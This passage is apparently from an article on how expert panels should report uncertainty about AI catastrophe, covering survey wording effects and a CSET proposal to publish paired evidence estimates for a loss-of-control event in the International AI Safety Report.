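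Defenders of the report can answer that printing a number that only looks scientific would be worse. The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. A reader of the institute's tournament results pointed out that the public's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds instead of percentages. Wording probably affects experts less, but nobody has checked how much less.

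*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests a way to report uncertainty without relying on a single number. Policymakers would ask separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose a panel member gives 5% to the first and 40% to the second. The remaining 55% represents ignorance, so the probability could be anywhere from 5% to 60%. Another member might give 15% and 80%, which leaves a range of 15% to 20%. Both could honestly answer "about 18%" if asked for their p(doom), although the first member is far less sure what the probability is.

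The International AI Safety Report could print these pairs of numbers for one defined event, with a sentence from each member about what would change theirs. Governments might object to seeing how much their nominees disagree. But the entries could be anonymous, and a minister could quickly see how many members find a loss of control implausible.
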